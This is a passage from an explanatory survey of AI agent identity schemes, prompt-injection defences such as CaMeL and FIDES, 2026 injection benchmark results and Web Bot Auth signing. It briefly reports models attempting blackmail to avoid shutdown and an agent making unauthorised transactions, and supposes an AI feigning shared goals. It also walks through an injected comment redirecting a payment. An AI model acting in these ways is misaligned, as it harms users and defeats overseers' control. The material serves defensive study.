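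The boundaries between instances are drawn this way because the rail company wants to know whatever in an agent's past could affect what it does next, and another user's conversation with the same model normally has no such effect. A branch does inherit the history before the split, so its ID links back to the original. Chan and colleagues point out that with such links, a different definition of an instance could give the rail company the same information. The choice of definition then mostly affects how the records are organized.

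But a user can easily evade this bookkeeping by pasting an old conversation into a new session, which gives the new instance the same memories without the link. The provider could search for similar inputs, but this means reading users' conversations more closely, so the researchers would reserve it for high-stakes uses.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity, which people often run together:

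- The model is the trained artifact, with its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its architecture.
- The agent is a configuration of the model, with a system prompt, tools and credentials.
- The workload is one running process on a particular machine.
- Delegated identity is the authority that a person or organisation has granted, and any of the other three can carry it.

Suppose a provider runs one model in three configurations, for travel, shopping and expense claims. At noon it has 1,000 instances running for 200 principals: 600 for travel, 300 for shopping and 100 for expenses. One principal, Ana, has five instances, including two for travel.

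| Identifier | Different values at noon | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Which instances might share a flaw in the model? | Which of the 1,000 did something wrong? |
| Configured agent | 3 | Which instances have the faulty booking instructions? | Which of the 600 travel instances reserved the seats? |
| Running instance | 1,000 | Which copy should the provider stop? | Who sent it, and what was it allowed to do? |
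| Delegated authority, by principal | 200 | Who authorised the purchase, and up to what price? | Which of Ana's five instances made it? |

Even the configuration and the principal together do not always identify a single instance. Three configurations and 200 principals make at most 600 pairs, so with 1,000 instances, some pairs must cover more than one. For example, the two travel instances working for Ana share a pair. If one is hijacked, blocking that pair would also stop the other.

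The right number of agents therefore depends on why somebody is counting. If the rail company offers one discounted ticket per customer, it could sell 1,000 tickets if it counts instances, but at most 200 if it counts principals. Neither count measures how many independent observers think the line is closed, because a thousand instances of one model may all have misread the same page in the same way.

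The levels also do not correspond one to one in practice. A workload credential covers a process, while an instance in the sense of *IDs for AI Systems* is a conversation, and one process can handle many conversations. *AID-1* (2026), an unfinished draft published through the IETF, which develops internet standards, treats model names, deployment IDs, API credentials and public keys as insufficient by themselves to establish identity or delegated authority.

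### Why an agent is not like a person with a passport

A passport photograph can identify someone years later because a person has one body, which lasts for decades and which nobody can duplicate. Otsuka and colleagues compare people and agents in what they are made of, how long they persist, how others can verify them and what legal standing they have. They conclude that identity systems for people cannot simply be extended to agents.

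Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the private key can start a second instance that passes the same checks as the first. According to Otsuka and colleagues, nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying it to particular hardware. Tying it to hardware would show which machine holds the key, but one machine can still run many conversations.

Records and penalties are less effective when agents are short-lived. Points on a licence give a driver a reason to drive carefully next year, but Ana's agent may exist for only ten minutes and be gone before anyone files a record of a bad incident. The provider and Ana will still be there, so it makes sense to attach lasting records to them or to the configuration.

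An agent's prompt can change after certification, so the agent that acts may differ from the one that was certified. An auditor might test the travel agent on Monday. If the provider rewrites its instructions on Tuesday, or a web page injects new ones, the weights stay the same and so does any fingerprint computed from them. *IDs for AI Systems* offers an aircraft's tail number as a better comparison than a passport, because it leads to a maintenance history. The comparison is limited, however, because an agent, unlike an aircraft, can be changed by text it encounters and copied while it is running.

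### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. An AI assistant offers to speed up its user's home internet, and the user accepts. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI visits the user because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. An agent with a build number that nobody recognises approved one of the routes, and some of the other agents no longer exist. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

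Arbel and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher, argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for AIs. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a responsible human, much as banks must know which customer is behind a payment. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with stable and coherent goals, regardless of which models or copies make up each unit. They cite *IDs for AI Systems* as one of the approaches that could provide thin identity but not thick identity.

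Their case for thick identity runs as follows:

1. Agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and they pursue goals that can differ from those of their makers and users.
2. Penalties for humans will therefore not prevent every harm, because the humans do not fully control the agents.
3. The law will sometimes have to penalise the AI itself, for instance by confiscating assets that it needs.
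4. A penalty deters a capable agent only if it sets back that agent's own goals.
5. So the law has to know which AIs share which goals.

The argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious. It requires only that they plan ahead and avoid what would obstruct their plans.

Arbel and colleagues propose creating such units through the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts must carry a digital certificate. Thin identity follows from ownership, since the certificate links each act to the A-corp, and so to its owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. AIs need money and, above all, computing power to achieve their goals, and they would hold both through the A-corp. The AI in charge would therefore be careful to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. An A-corp that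 chose these AIs badly would waste its resources and fail, so each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with one set of goals.

The first two steps are plausible, and Arbel and colleagues cite experiments that support them. Under some conditions, models have attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. But this finding complicates the third and fourth steps, because a model that resorts to blackmail when threatened is responding to the incentive in a way a court would not want. Deterrence also requires an agent that still has goals when the penalty arrives. An agent that wants only to buy Ana's ticket before 18:00 loses nothing if a court fines its A-corp in March. Thick identity is therefore of little use for errands like hers, where knowing the provider and Ana is enough. The case for it is stronger when agents run for months and manage their own money.

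The A-corp also leaves its AI manager to work out which AIs share its goals, because outsiders cannot tell. A subordinate could pretend to share them until it had access to the assets. Arbel and colleagues accept that managers will make mistakes and rely on competition to eliminate the worst A-corps. But competition rewards A-corps that keep their resources, including those that get rich through undetected fraud. Coherent goals make an A-corp easier to deter, but only if it is caught often enough and the penalty exceeds the gain.

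An AI that wants to sign a contract has to use the certificate, because otherwise the contract has no effect. But the agent that connected to the contractor's network did not need legal recognition to do so. Investigators could trace such an act to an A-corp only through the computing power or network access behind it, which works only if AIs cannot easily get those elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect that voluntary adoption will be insufficient.

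### Four layers for one agent

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, try to combine several kinds of evidence about an agent in one scheme, named ABCD after its layers:

- The algorithmic fingerprint ties the identity to a particular model, using a hash of the model and information about its origin.
- The behavioural fingerprint records how the agent performs over time, so that others can notice if its operator swaps the model.
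- The cryptographic identity is a decentralised identifier, which the operator creates from a public key without a central registrar.
- Delegation ties the agent's actions to a human, with limits on what it may do and for how long.

The scheme is meant to guard against an operator who registers an honest agent, builds a good reputation and then secretly substitutes a malicious model. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier framework that stores the model's hash as a fixed entry and relies on a trusted issuer to vouch for it. An attacker who controls the issuer can have it approve the new model. They argue that checking the agent's behaviour would catch the swap without relying on the issuer.

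Their evidence is mainly formal. They set out a mathematical model and state three theorems about detecting tampering, resisting Sybil attacks and impersonation, and enforcing time limits. They also apply the scheme to a scenario in which one agent impersonates another. The theorems hold only under their assumptions, and the results here depend heavily on them. The scheme doesn't require trusted hardware, so that it can run on any machine. The rail company therefore receives a hash but cannot inspect the weights on the provider's server, and a dishonest provider can send the hash of one model while running another.

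Detection then depends on behaviour, for which Otsuka and colleagues see no stable anchor, because outputs vary anyway and an honest change of prompt alters them too. A careful attacker would also make the substitute misbehave rarely. If it does so on one request in 10,000, a checker who examines 100 random requests has about a 1% chance of seeing even one bad answer:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

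With 10,000 requests, the chance rises to about 63% if the checker recognises the bad answer. Behavioural checks should be much better at catching a crude swap that changes the agent's ordinary performance.

Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. If so, Douceur's argument about Sybil attacks applies, and keys cannot show how many parties are present. Any protection has to come from the delegation layer, either through a link to a human who has been verified and counted once or through collateral that makes each identity expensive. Personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person without revealing which one, are meant to supply the link to a human.

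### Theft, tracking and agents that never register

A stolen ID can be worse than none. If an attacker's agent sends spam under the ID of Ana's agent, the complaints go to Ana, who may not know enough about the system to defend herself. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues reply that everyone who can see an ID should be able to learn that it has been compromised, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Lending is harder to deal with, because nobody can easily stop one agent from buying something and handing it to another, just as shops cannot stop adults from buying alcohol for minors. Users might still hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation.

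IDs can also help attackers choose their victims. Leaked records might show which agents handle a lot of money and which sites they visit. Someone who knew that Ana's agent checked the same fare page every morning would know where to plant an injection. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* identifies this danger and leaves how to defend against it as an open research question.

Surveillance is the broadest objection. As agents take over more of what people do online, a record of an agent's activity comes close to a record of its user's life. Companies could track a long-lived ID across sites, as they do with cookies, and governments could force providers to reveal who is behind it. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes collecting more information only where the risk is higher, and limiting how many records anyone can see and in how much detail. Chan and colleagues add that a trusted intermediary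 could hold the user's name and release it only when needed, such as in a legal case. These measures would help, but they depend on restraint by organisations that often gain from having the data. Access rules also can't remove the trade-off between preventing tracking and keeping an incident history. An ID that changed with every session would be harder to track, but it would lose that history, which was one of the reasons for having an ID.

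Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run an agent on a home computer, with no provider to issue an ID or keep a log. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that companies renting out computing power could question customers who run very large numbers of agents, and that banks and other services could refuse agents without identifiers. To avoid locking out honest users, both 2024 papers take Let's Encrypt as a model for issuing IDs cheaply and automatically.

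Automatic issuing makes registration easy for everyone, so one person could obtain a thousand IDs. Refusing all agents without IDs would also push people towards a few large providers, whose terms or logging they may dislike. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore recommends that websites keep serving agents without IDs, at a reduced rate if necessary. A malicious user can accept the reduced rate, or have the agent use an ordinary browser and pass as a human visitor.

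## 2025: keeping untrusted content from steering an agent's actions

A valid agent identifier helps the rail company trace a hijacked agent, but it doesn't make it harder for the comment under the fare to hijack the agent. Spotlighting and the trained instruction hierarchy relied on the model to ignore instructions in such text, so they could not guarantee that the next attack would fail.

CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, are instead designed on the assumption that a model reading hostile text will sometimes obey it. In both, ordinary program code records where each value came from and blocks actions that the value should not influence. The code applies its rules in the same way however persuasive the text is. This approach, called information-flow control, dates from the same years as Biba's integrity levels.

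### Two models and an interpreter

Both systems build on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, the pattern keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the agent's steps. A second model reads the untrusted data but has no tools, so it cannot act on what it reads.

CaMeL comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), whose lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts: a privileged model that plans, a quarantined model that reads, and an interpreter that runs the plan. For Ana's errand, they would work as follows:

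1. The privileged model reads Ana's request, and nothing from the web, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the fare page.
3. The quarantined model reads the page and returns the values that the program asks for, such as the fare.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and keeps that record attached as the program uses the value.
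5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a security policy and either makes the call or refuses it.

In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
page  = open("fare page of the rail company")
fare  = read(page, "price of the ticket")
payee = read(page, "account to pay")
if fare <= 80: pay(payee, fare)
```

The privileged model finishes writing the program before the agent opens the page, so the stranger's comment cannot add a line that buys a gift voucher. The comment can still affect the values that the quarantined model returns, including the account to pay, so CaMeL also needs the records and the policy.

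*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL's checks with a sandbox, which restricts what a whole program can reach. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each tool call and where its data came from, so it can allow one email and refuse another.

The interpreter could still contain mistakes. CaMeL's programs use a restricted version of Python, a language in which variables can change type, errors can redirect the program, and code can inspect itself. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, these features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. The paper recommends a small, purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

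### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, developed at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data for integrity, as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and for confidentiality, as public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high).

When software derives a value *z* from two others, *x* and *y*, the new value gets the join of their labels, written

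*ℓ(z)* = *ℓ(x)* ⊔ *ℓ(y)*.

The join takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. Ana's discount card number is trusted and secret, while the fare page is untrusted and public. A note that combines the two is therefore untrusted and secret.

A confidentiality label can also list everyone who is allowed to read the data. When data is combined, the new label keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana, the provider and the rail company are allowed to read her card number, but only Ana and the provider are allowed to read her calendar, then the rail company is not allowed to read a text based on both. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written the data, and the label for combined data includes everyone on either list. Ana wrote the request, and the rail company or any visitor may have written part of the page, so all of them may have influenced a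 text based on both.

A language model makes labels hard to track because nobody can reliably tell which words in its input shaped its output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. In a basic agent, which puts every tool result into one conversation, a single untrusted comment makes the whole conversation untrusted. The agent then loses the right to take consequential actions, as a program does under Biba's low-water mark policy.

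FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data from the planning model. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, the code stores it in memory and shows the model only a variable name. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents, for example to forward three emails to a colleague. If it needs a summary, it has an isolated model write one, which also goes into a variable. The planning model can open a variable, but the conversation then takes on the label of its contents.

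Before each tool call, the code checks rules based on the labels. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones:

- A consequential call may go ahead only if the join of the labels on the call and all its arguments is trusted.
- A call that sends data to a set of recipients *R* may go ahead only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people allowed to read that data.

The second rule does not prevent an injection from influencing the agent, but it limits what the attacker can obtain. The first rule can be too strict, because someone who asks for a summary of web pages wants untrusted text. FIDES can therefore set a separate rule for each of a tool's arguments. For a tool that sends messages, it can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

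Some tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it reads. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails proposes a meeting. The isolated model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. The planning model may then read the answer, which is still untrusted but carries only one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction. A choice from a fixed list carries somewhat more, and free text has no such limit. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph.

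### The wrong payee

Suppose the stranger comments under the fare that the rail company has changed banks and that customers should now pay into account 417. The isolated model returns 417 as the account to pay, along with the fare, 62 euros. The code marks both values as untrusted because they came from a page that strangers can write on.

The planning model then requests a payment using the two variables. It has not seen the account number, but the code looks up the values and their labels before it makes the call:

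| Part of the payment | Value | Source | Integrity | Rule for this part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Buy a ticket | Ana's request | Trusted | Must be trusted | Allowed |
| Payee | Account 417 | Fare page | Untrusted | Must be trusted | Refused |
| Amount | 62 euros | Fare page | Untrusted | Any number up to 80 | Allowed |

The code blocks the payment because the payee fails its check. This does not require recognising the comment as an attack or judging its wording. Copying the account number into a summary would not help the attacker either, because the summary would inherit the label.

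The same rule would block the rail company's real account number if the agent took it from that page. The agent therefore needs another source for the payee, such as a list Ana has approved or a directory the provider maintains. Or the rail company could offer a tool that returns its account number and visitors' comments in separate fields. FIDES can label each field separately, but someone must first establish that strangers cannot write in the account field.

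The page also affects whether the program pays, because the program compares the fare listed there with Ana's limit. The comparison produces a yes or no, which a policy can accept. An attacker who changes the fare can stop the purchase or let it go ahead, but cannot redirect the money.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The injected text in their attack named the tools that the agent could call. A basic agent without rules carried out 152 injected tasks. Asking the model to discard unneeded tools at the start reduced this to 20. FIDES with its rules switched off allowed 21, because the planning model could open an untrusted variable and continue as usual. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent.

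The finding of zero successful attacks depends partly on how the researchers set up and scored the test. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels covered every place where the benchmark put an attack. A real provider would not have that list. AgentDojo's own checks still counted three successful attacks against FIDES and 20 against the basic agent. After inspecting such cases by hand, the researchers excluded those in which the rules had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only the text of an answer. The result therefore shows that no attack broke the rules they had written, but an attacker may still have got something he wanted.

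The rules also cost a good deal of usefulness. These are the shares of user tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked:

| Setting | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, rules | FIDES, no rules | FIDES, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
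| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% under the same rules. FIDES did not outperform the basic agent on travel tasks, because the policy allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaked. The basic agent could therefore work almost as it did without rules, while FIDES still had to work with variables. A payment like Ana's would need a stricter rule.

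About 24 of the 34 points lost came from the variables and the isolated model, since FIDES completed only 61% of tasks even without rules. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to query the isolated model for the information it needed. A better model can reduce this loss. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, FIDES without rules came within 6.3 points of the basic agent. With rules, it beat the basic agent by 16 points.

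The other losses are harder to avoid because the rules are supposed to cause them. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, and the rules then block the bank transfer, even if the user wrote the file. A stronger model would be blocked too. The system could ask the user to approve the transfer, but Costa and colleagues warn that users get tired of frequent requests, and an attacker can try to talk them into approving.

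Under attack, FIDES with rules completed 50% of tasks on average, while the basic agent without rules completed 72%, down from 84%. The basic agent was thus still more useful, but in many cases it also did what the attacker wanted. Whether FIDES is worth the lost usefulness depends on how much harm a hijacking could do. An agent that can empty Ana's bank account probably needs it, but one that only looks up train times may not.

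The evidence on CaMeL's usefulness is more favourable but less detailed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks.

Outside a benchmark, much of the work is assigning the labels. Authentication can help with some of them. For instance, mail servers can authenticate the domain of a sender's address, so an agent might treat the address as trusted and the body of the email as untrusted. Costa and colleagues also mention running a document through an injection detector and marking it as trusted if it passes. But the guarantee would then be only as good as the detector, which an attacker can try to fool.

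### Injection rates of 2026 models

In tests in late 2025, attackers who adapted their text to each defence could still break earlier defences that relied on the model. Providers have nevertheless kept training their models to resist injections, which now succeed considerably less often.

Many of the attack success rates published for 2026 come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to measure their weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Gray Swan test with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

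Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), also reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same card reports 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's card reports 27.0%. The conditions evidently differed, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra are not directly comparable.

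Gray Swan later published its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, and says it pays for its public tests itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models did slightly worse, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to anyone who runs an agent without further protection.

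Safeguards around the model can matter just as much. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, in tests where it operated a browser and reasoned before acting. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 browser scenarios. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet on the web, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level:

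1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023.

Real attackers choose their pages deliberately, and they can keep changing the text until it works and then reuse it. A comment that hijacks only 0.2% of the agents that read it would hijack about 2,000 out of a million. Gray Swan's test attacks may be stronger than a typical comment, which would make the real figure lower, but a determined attacker would also use a strong attack.

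A provider's own test results need careful reading when the tests resemble the model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The result was less impressive on Gray Swan's attacks, with 15 attempts each. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

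New attacks continue to appear. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but Gray Swan's attack success rate for Carbon is also above zero. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

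Low injection rates and information-flow rules can work together. A well-trained isolated model is less likely to return a false payee, and if it does, the rule still blocks the payment.

### What the labels leave open

Even a perfectly enforced rule does not guarantee that the agent's plan is correct. If the planning model misunderstands Ana's request and buys a ticket for the wrong day, everything that went into the purchase can still carry a trusted label. Such errors still happen. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases without the usual instructions on when to ask for approval, and in 4.3% with them.

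The labels also track only direct flows of data. If Ana's limit of 80 euros is secret, the rules can stop the agent from sending it to the rail site. But if the agent buys at 79 euros and leaves at 81, a site that varies its prices can work out the limit. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because a rule against every such leak would, in practice, stop the agent from doing almost anything in public after reading something secret.

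The more important limit for Ana is that the price may be false. The labels protect the choice of action and any argument that must be trusted, such as the payee, but they do not ensure the truth of a value that the rules allow to come from an untrusted source. If the fare page shows 79 euros for a seat that costs 49, the payment still goes through, because the payee is correct and the amount is a number below 80. A page can also steer the agent by falsely reporting that the cheaper train is full. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) shows that checks on an agent's actions can approve a purchase based on such a false claim, because the purchase would be reasonable if the claim were true.

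As with Biba's levels, a trusted label does not make a value true or a decision sound. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It looked only at the amounts, which carried a trusted label, and decided that a large one was suspicious. It then changed the password without reading what the payment was for, which the rules allowed.

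## 2025 to 2026: signed web requests and the recognition of unsigned agents

Labels protect Ana's agent from the fare page, but the rail company still cannot tell whose agent is reading it. The agent identifiers proposed in 2024 were meant to solve this, but the proposals did not include tests. A narrower scheme, Web Bot Auth, is now in use on websites. The provider signs its agents' web requests, and a site checks the signature to identify the provider.

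Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts on signing automated web requests to the IETF's web engineers in May 2025. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the protocol as of 1 September 2026. Meunier works for Cloudflare, a content-delivery network whose servers stand between many websites and their visitors, and Major works for Google. Their protocol builds on RFC 9421, the IETF's general standard for signing parts of a web message, and adds a way for a site to find the right public key.

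### From the key directory to the site's check

The provider first publishes its public keys in a directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own domain. Its software then adds three headers (lines of information that accompany a web request) to what the agent sends. A request for the fare page might look like this, with the long values shortened and the second header broken over several lines:

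```
GET /fares?to=porto HTTP/1.1
Host: rail.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://provider.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@target-uri" "signature-agent";key="sig")
                 ;created=1790866800;expires=1790866860
                 ;keyid="k7Xb...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:hT3k...:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET` and `Host` | The agent wants a page from rail.example, as any browser might |
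| `Signature-Agent` | The provider's domain, where the site can find the key directory |
| The list in brackets | The signed parts: the method (`GET`), the full address of the page and the `Signature-Agent` entry |
| `created` and `expires` | The provider signed at 15:00 UTC on 1 October 2026, and the signature is good for 60 seconds |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key, for finding it in the directory |
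| `tag` | The signature belongs to Web Bot Auth and not to some other use of RFC 9421 |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |
| `sig` | A label that connects the three headers |

To produce the signature, the provider's software writes out each listed part with its value, adds the times, the key's fingerprint and the tag, and signs the resulting text with the private key. The rail site then does the following:

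1. It reads the headers and confirms that the tag is right and the signature has not expired.
2. It fetches the provider's directory over TLS, unless it already has a recent copy.
3. It finds the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid`.
4. It writes out the same text from the request that arrived and verifies the signature against it.

The site must look for the key in that provider's directory, not in a pool of all the keys it knows. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on his own domain, wait for the site to store it, and then sign a request that names Ana's provider. The site would find the attacker's key in the pool, accept the signature and hold the provider responsible for the request. The provider could not notice or stop this, because the site would never consult its directory.

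Meunier and Major recommend that sites distinguish three results when checking a request. A request is verified if everything matches, invalid if a check fails, and unverified if the site cannot decide, for example because the provider's directory is offline. Treating an unverified request as a forgery would penalize the provider's customers for an outage.

The protocol requires less than the example includes. A provider may sign only the site's domain name and the `Signature-Agent` entry, and the recommended maximum lifetime of a signature is 24 hours. Anyone who gets hold of such a request can reuse its signature on any page of the rail site until it expires. A site can ask for a nonce to prevent this, but the protocol doesn't require one.

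The signature also doesn't cover the body of a request unless the provider adds a hash of the body. Fetching a page needs no body, but a payment request would normally carry the amount there. If the provider omitted the hash, a proxy forwarding the agent's payment request could change 62 euros to 620 and the signature would still verify.

A provider that discovers a key has been stolen can only remove it from the directory. Sites keep accepting the key until their stored copies expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's sample directory.

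### What the signature proves about Ana's agent

A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key for a public key in the provider's directory signed those parts of the request. The fetch over TLS shows that whoever controls the provider's domain published that public key. The rail company can therefore recognise the same provider tomorrow, even if its keys or IP addresses have changed.

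All of a provider's instances can sign with one key, so the rail company could not tell from the signature which instance had reserved hundreds of seats. The company could only block the provider or complain to it. Meunier and Major advise a provider to give two agents separate keys and directories if it wants to distinguish them.

By design, the signature also does not identify Ana, since a key tied to one person would let every site track her. The protocol does not cover permission, so the agent still needs something like an OAuth token to use her discount card. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, an agent works through a browser on someone else's server, and both sign the request. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

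A signature does not guarantee good conduct. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, Google's agent of that name, some of whose requests are signed, does not obey robots.txt, while the comparable agents from OpenAI and Anthropic do. Signatures let a site trace misbehaviour to a provider's domain, but the provider can abandon that domain and start again on a new one. Domains are cheap, so Douceur's argument about Sybil attacks applies to signing providers as it did to travel sites. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this; they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

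### Who signs, and who checks

Google is testing the protocol with some of its own agents. Google added Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March 2026 and instructions for checking the signatures on 4 May, according to its *Changelog*. *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, so it advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings. A rail company that rejected every unsigned request with Google-Agent's user-agent string would therefore reject some genuine ones.

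For pages where speed matters, Google suggests responding first, checking the signature afterwards and applying any penalty to later requests. That may be acceptable for a page that displays fares, but it works poorly for ticket sales, because the sale could go through before the signature is checked. If the signature is forged, the site also needs another clue to the sender, such as the IP address, before it can apply a penalty.

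Other reports of adoption are less well documented. A blog explainer called *web-bot-auth* lists OpenAI's Operator among the agents that sign, and Cloudflare, Amazon's AWS and Vercel among the services that verify signatures. Google also writes that major content-delivery networks and bot-detection services support the protocol. Their support matters more than the number of individual sites, because a network can check signatures for all its customers, but it doesn't show how many customers use the results or how they use them.

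The card network Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Like Web Bot Auth, it uses signed requests, but it also distinguishes agents that are browsing from those about to pay, and lets an agent attach signed data about the customer and the payment. A shop that trusts Visa's judgement of which agents to admit would learn more than it does from Web Bot Auth, but not whether the agent had chosen the right thing to buy.

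The standard is behind schedule. The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025 and expected the main specifications to reach its approving body, the IESG, by April 2026. In September the Meunier and Major text had only just become a working-group document and had not yet reached the IESG. Details are still changing. The format of the `Signature-Agent` header has changed since earlier versions, and some agents still send the old format.

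The group's charter, on the page for IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, includes agents that act for users but excludes authenticating those users, rating the reputation of bots and detecting bots that do not take part. A separate proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would give signers a standard format for publishing information about themselves. Such a card could give the rail company a contact, although the information would come from the provider itself.

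### Agents that do not sign

Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major argue that a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person, a bot whose developer doesn't know about the protocol, or a bot trying to avoid identification. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents published in February 2026, found that most did not disclose by default to users or websites that they were AI.

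Nobody has a good count of agents on the web. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites Cloudflare's figure that over 50% of traffic is automated and Wikimedia's that about 35% of its traffic comes from bots. Both figures include search crawlers, archivers and link checkers as well as agents such as Ana's. They also measure traffic rather than visitors, and one crawler that copies a whole site can generate more traffic than thousands of shoppers. Cloudflare sees only the traffic that passes through its network, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against bots.

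A site can try to recognise an unsigned agent by its behaviour. Rescorla and Barnes mention a high volume of requests, short gaps between them and attempts to retrieve the entire site. These are good signs of a crawler, but they could miss Ana's agent, which might open only four pages and leave.

A site can also recognise an agent by its browser. Under the usual standard for automated browsers, the browser sets a flag that a page's scripts can read. Scripts can also check whether the screen size, fonts and graphics hardware match what the user-agent string implies, and on a rented server they may not. A site that combines many such details into a fingerprint can sometimes identify the software behind them. But an operator can remove the flag and imitate ordinary values. An agent that works inside Ana's own browser doesn't need to, because it has her screen, fonts and IP address.

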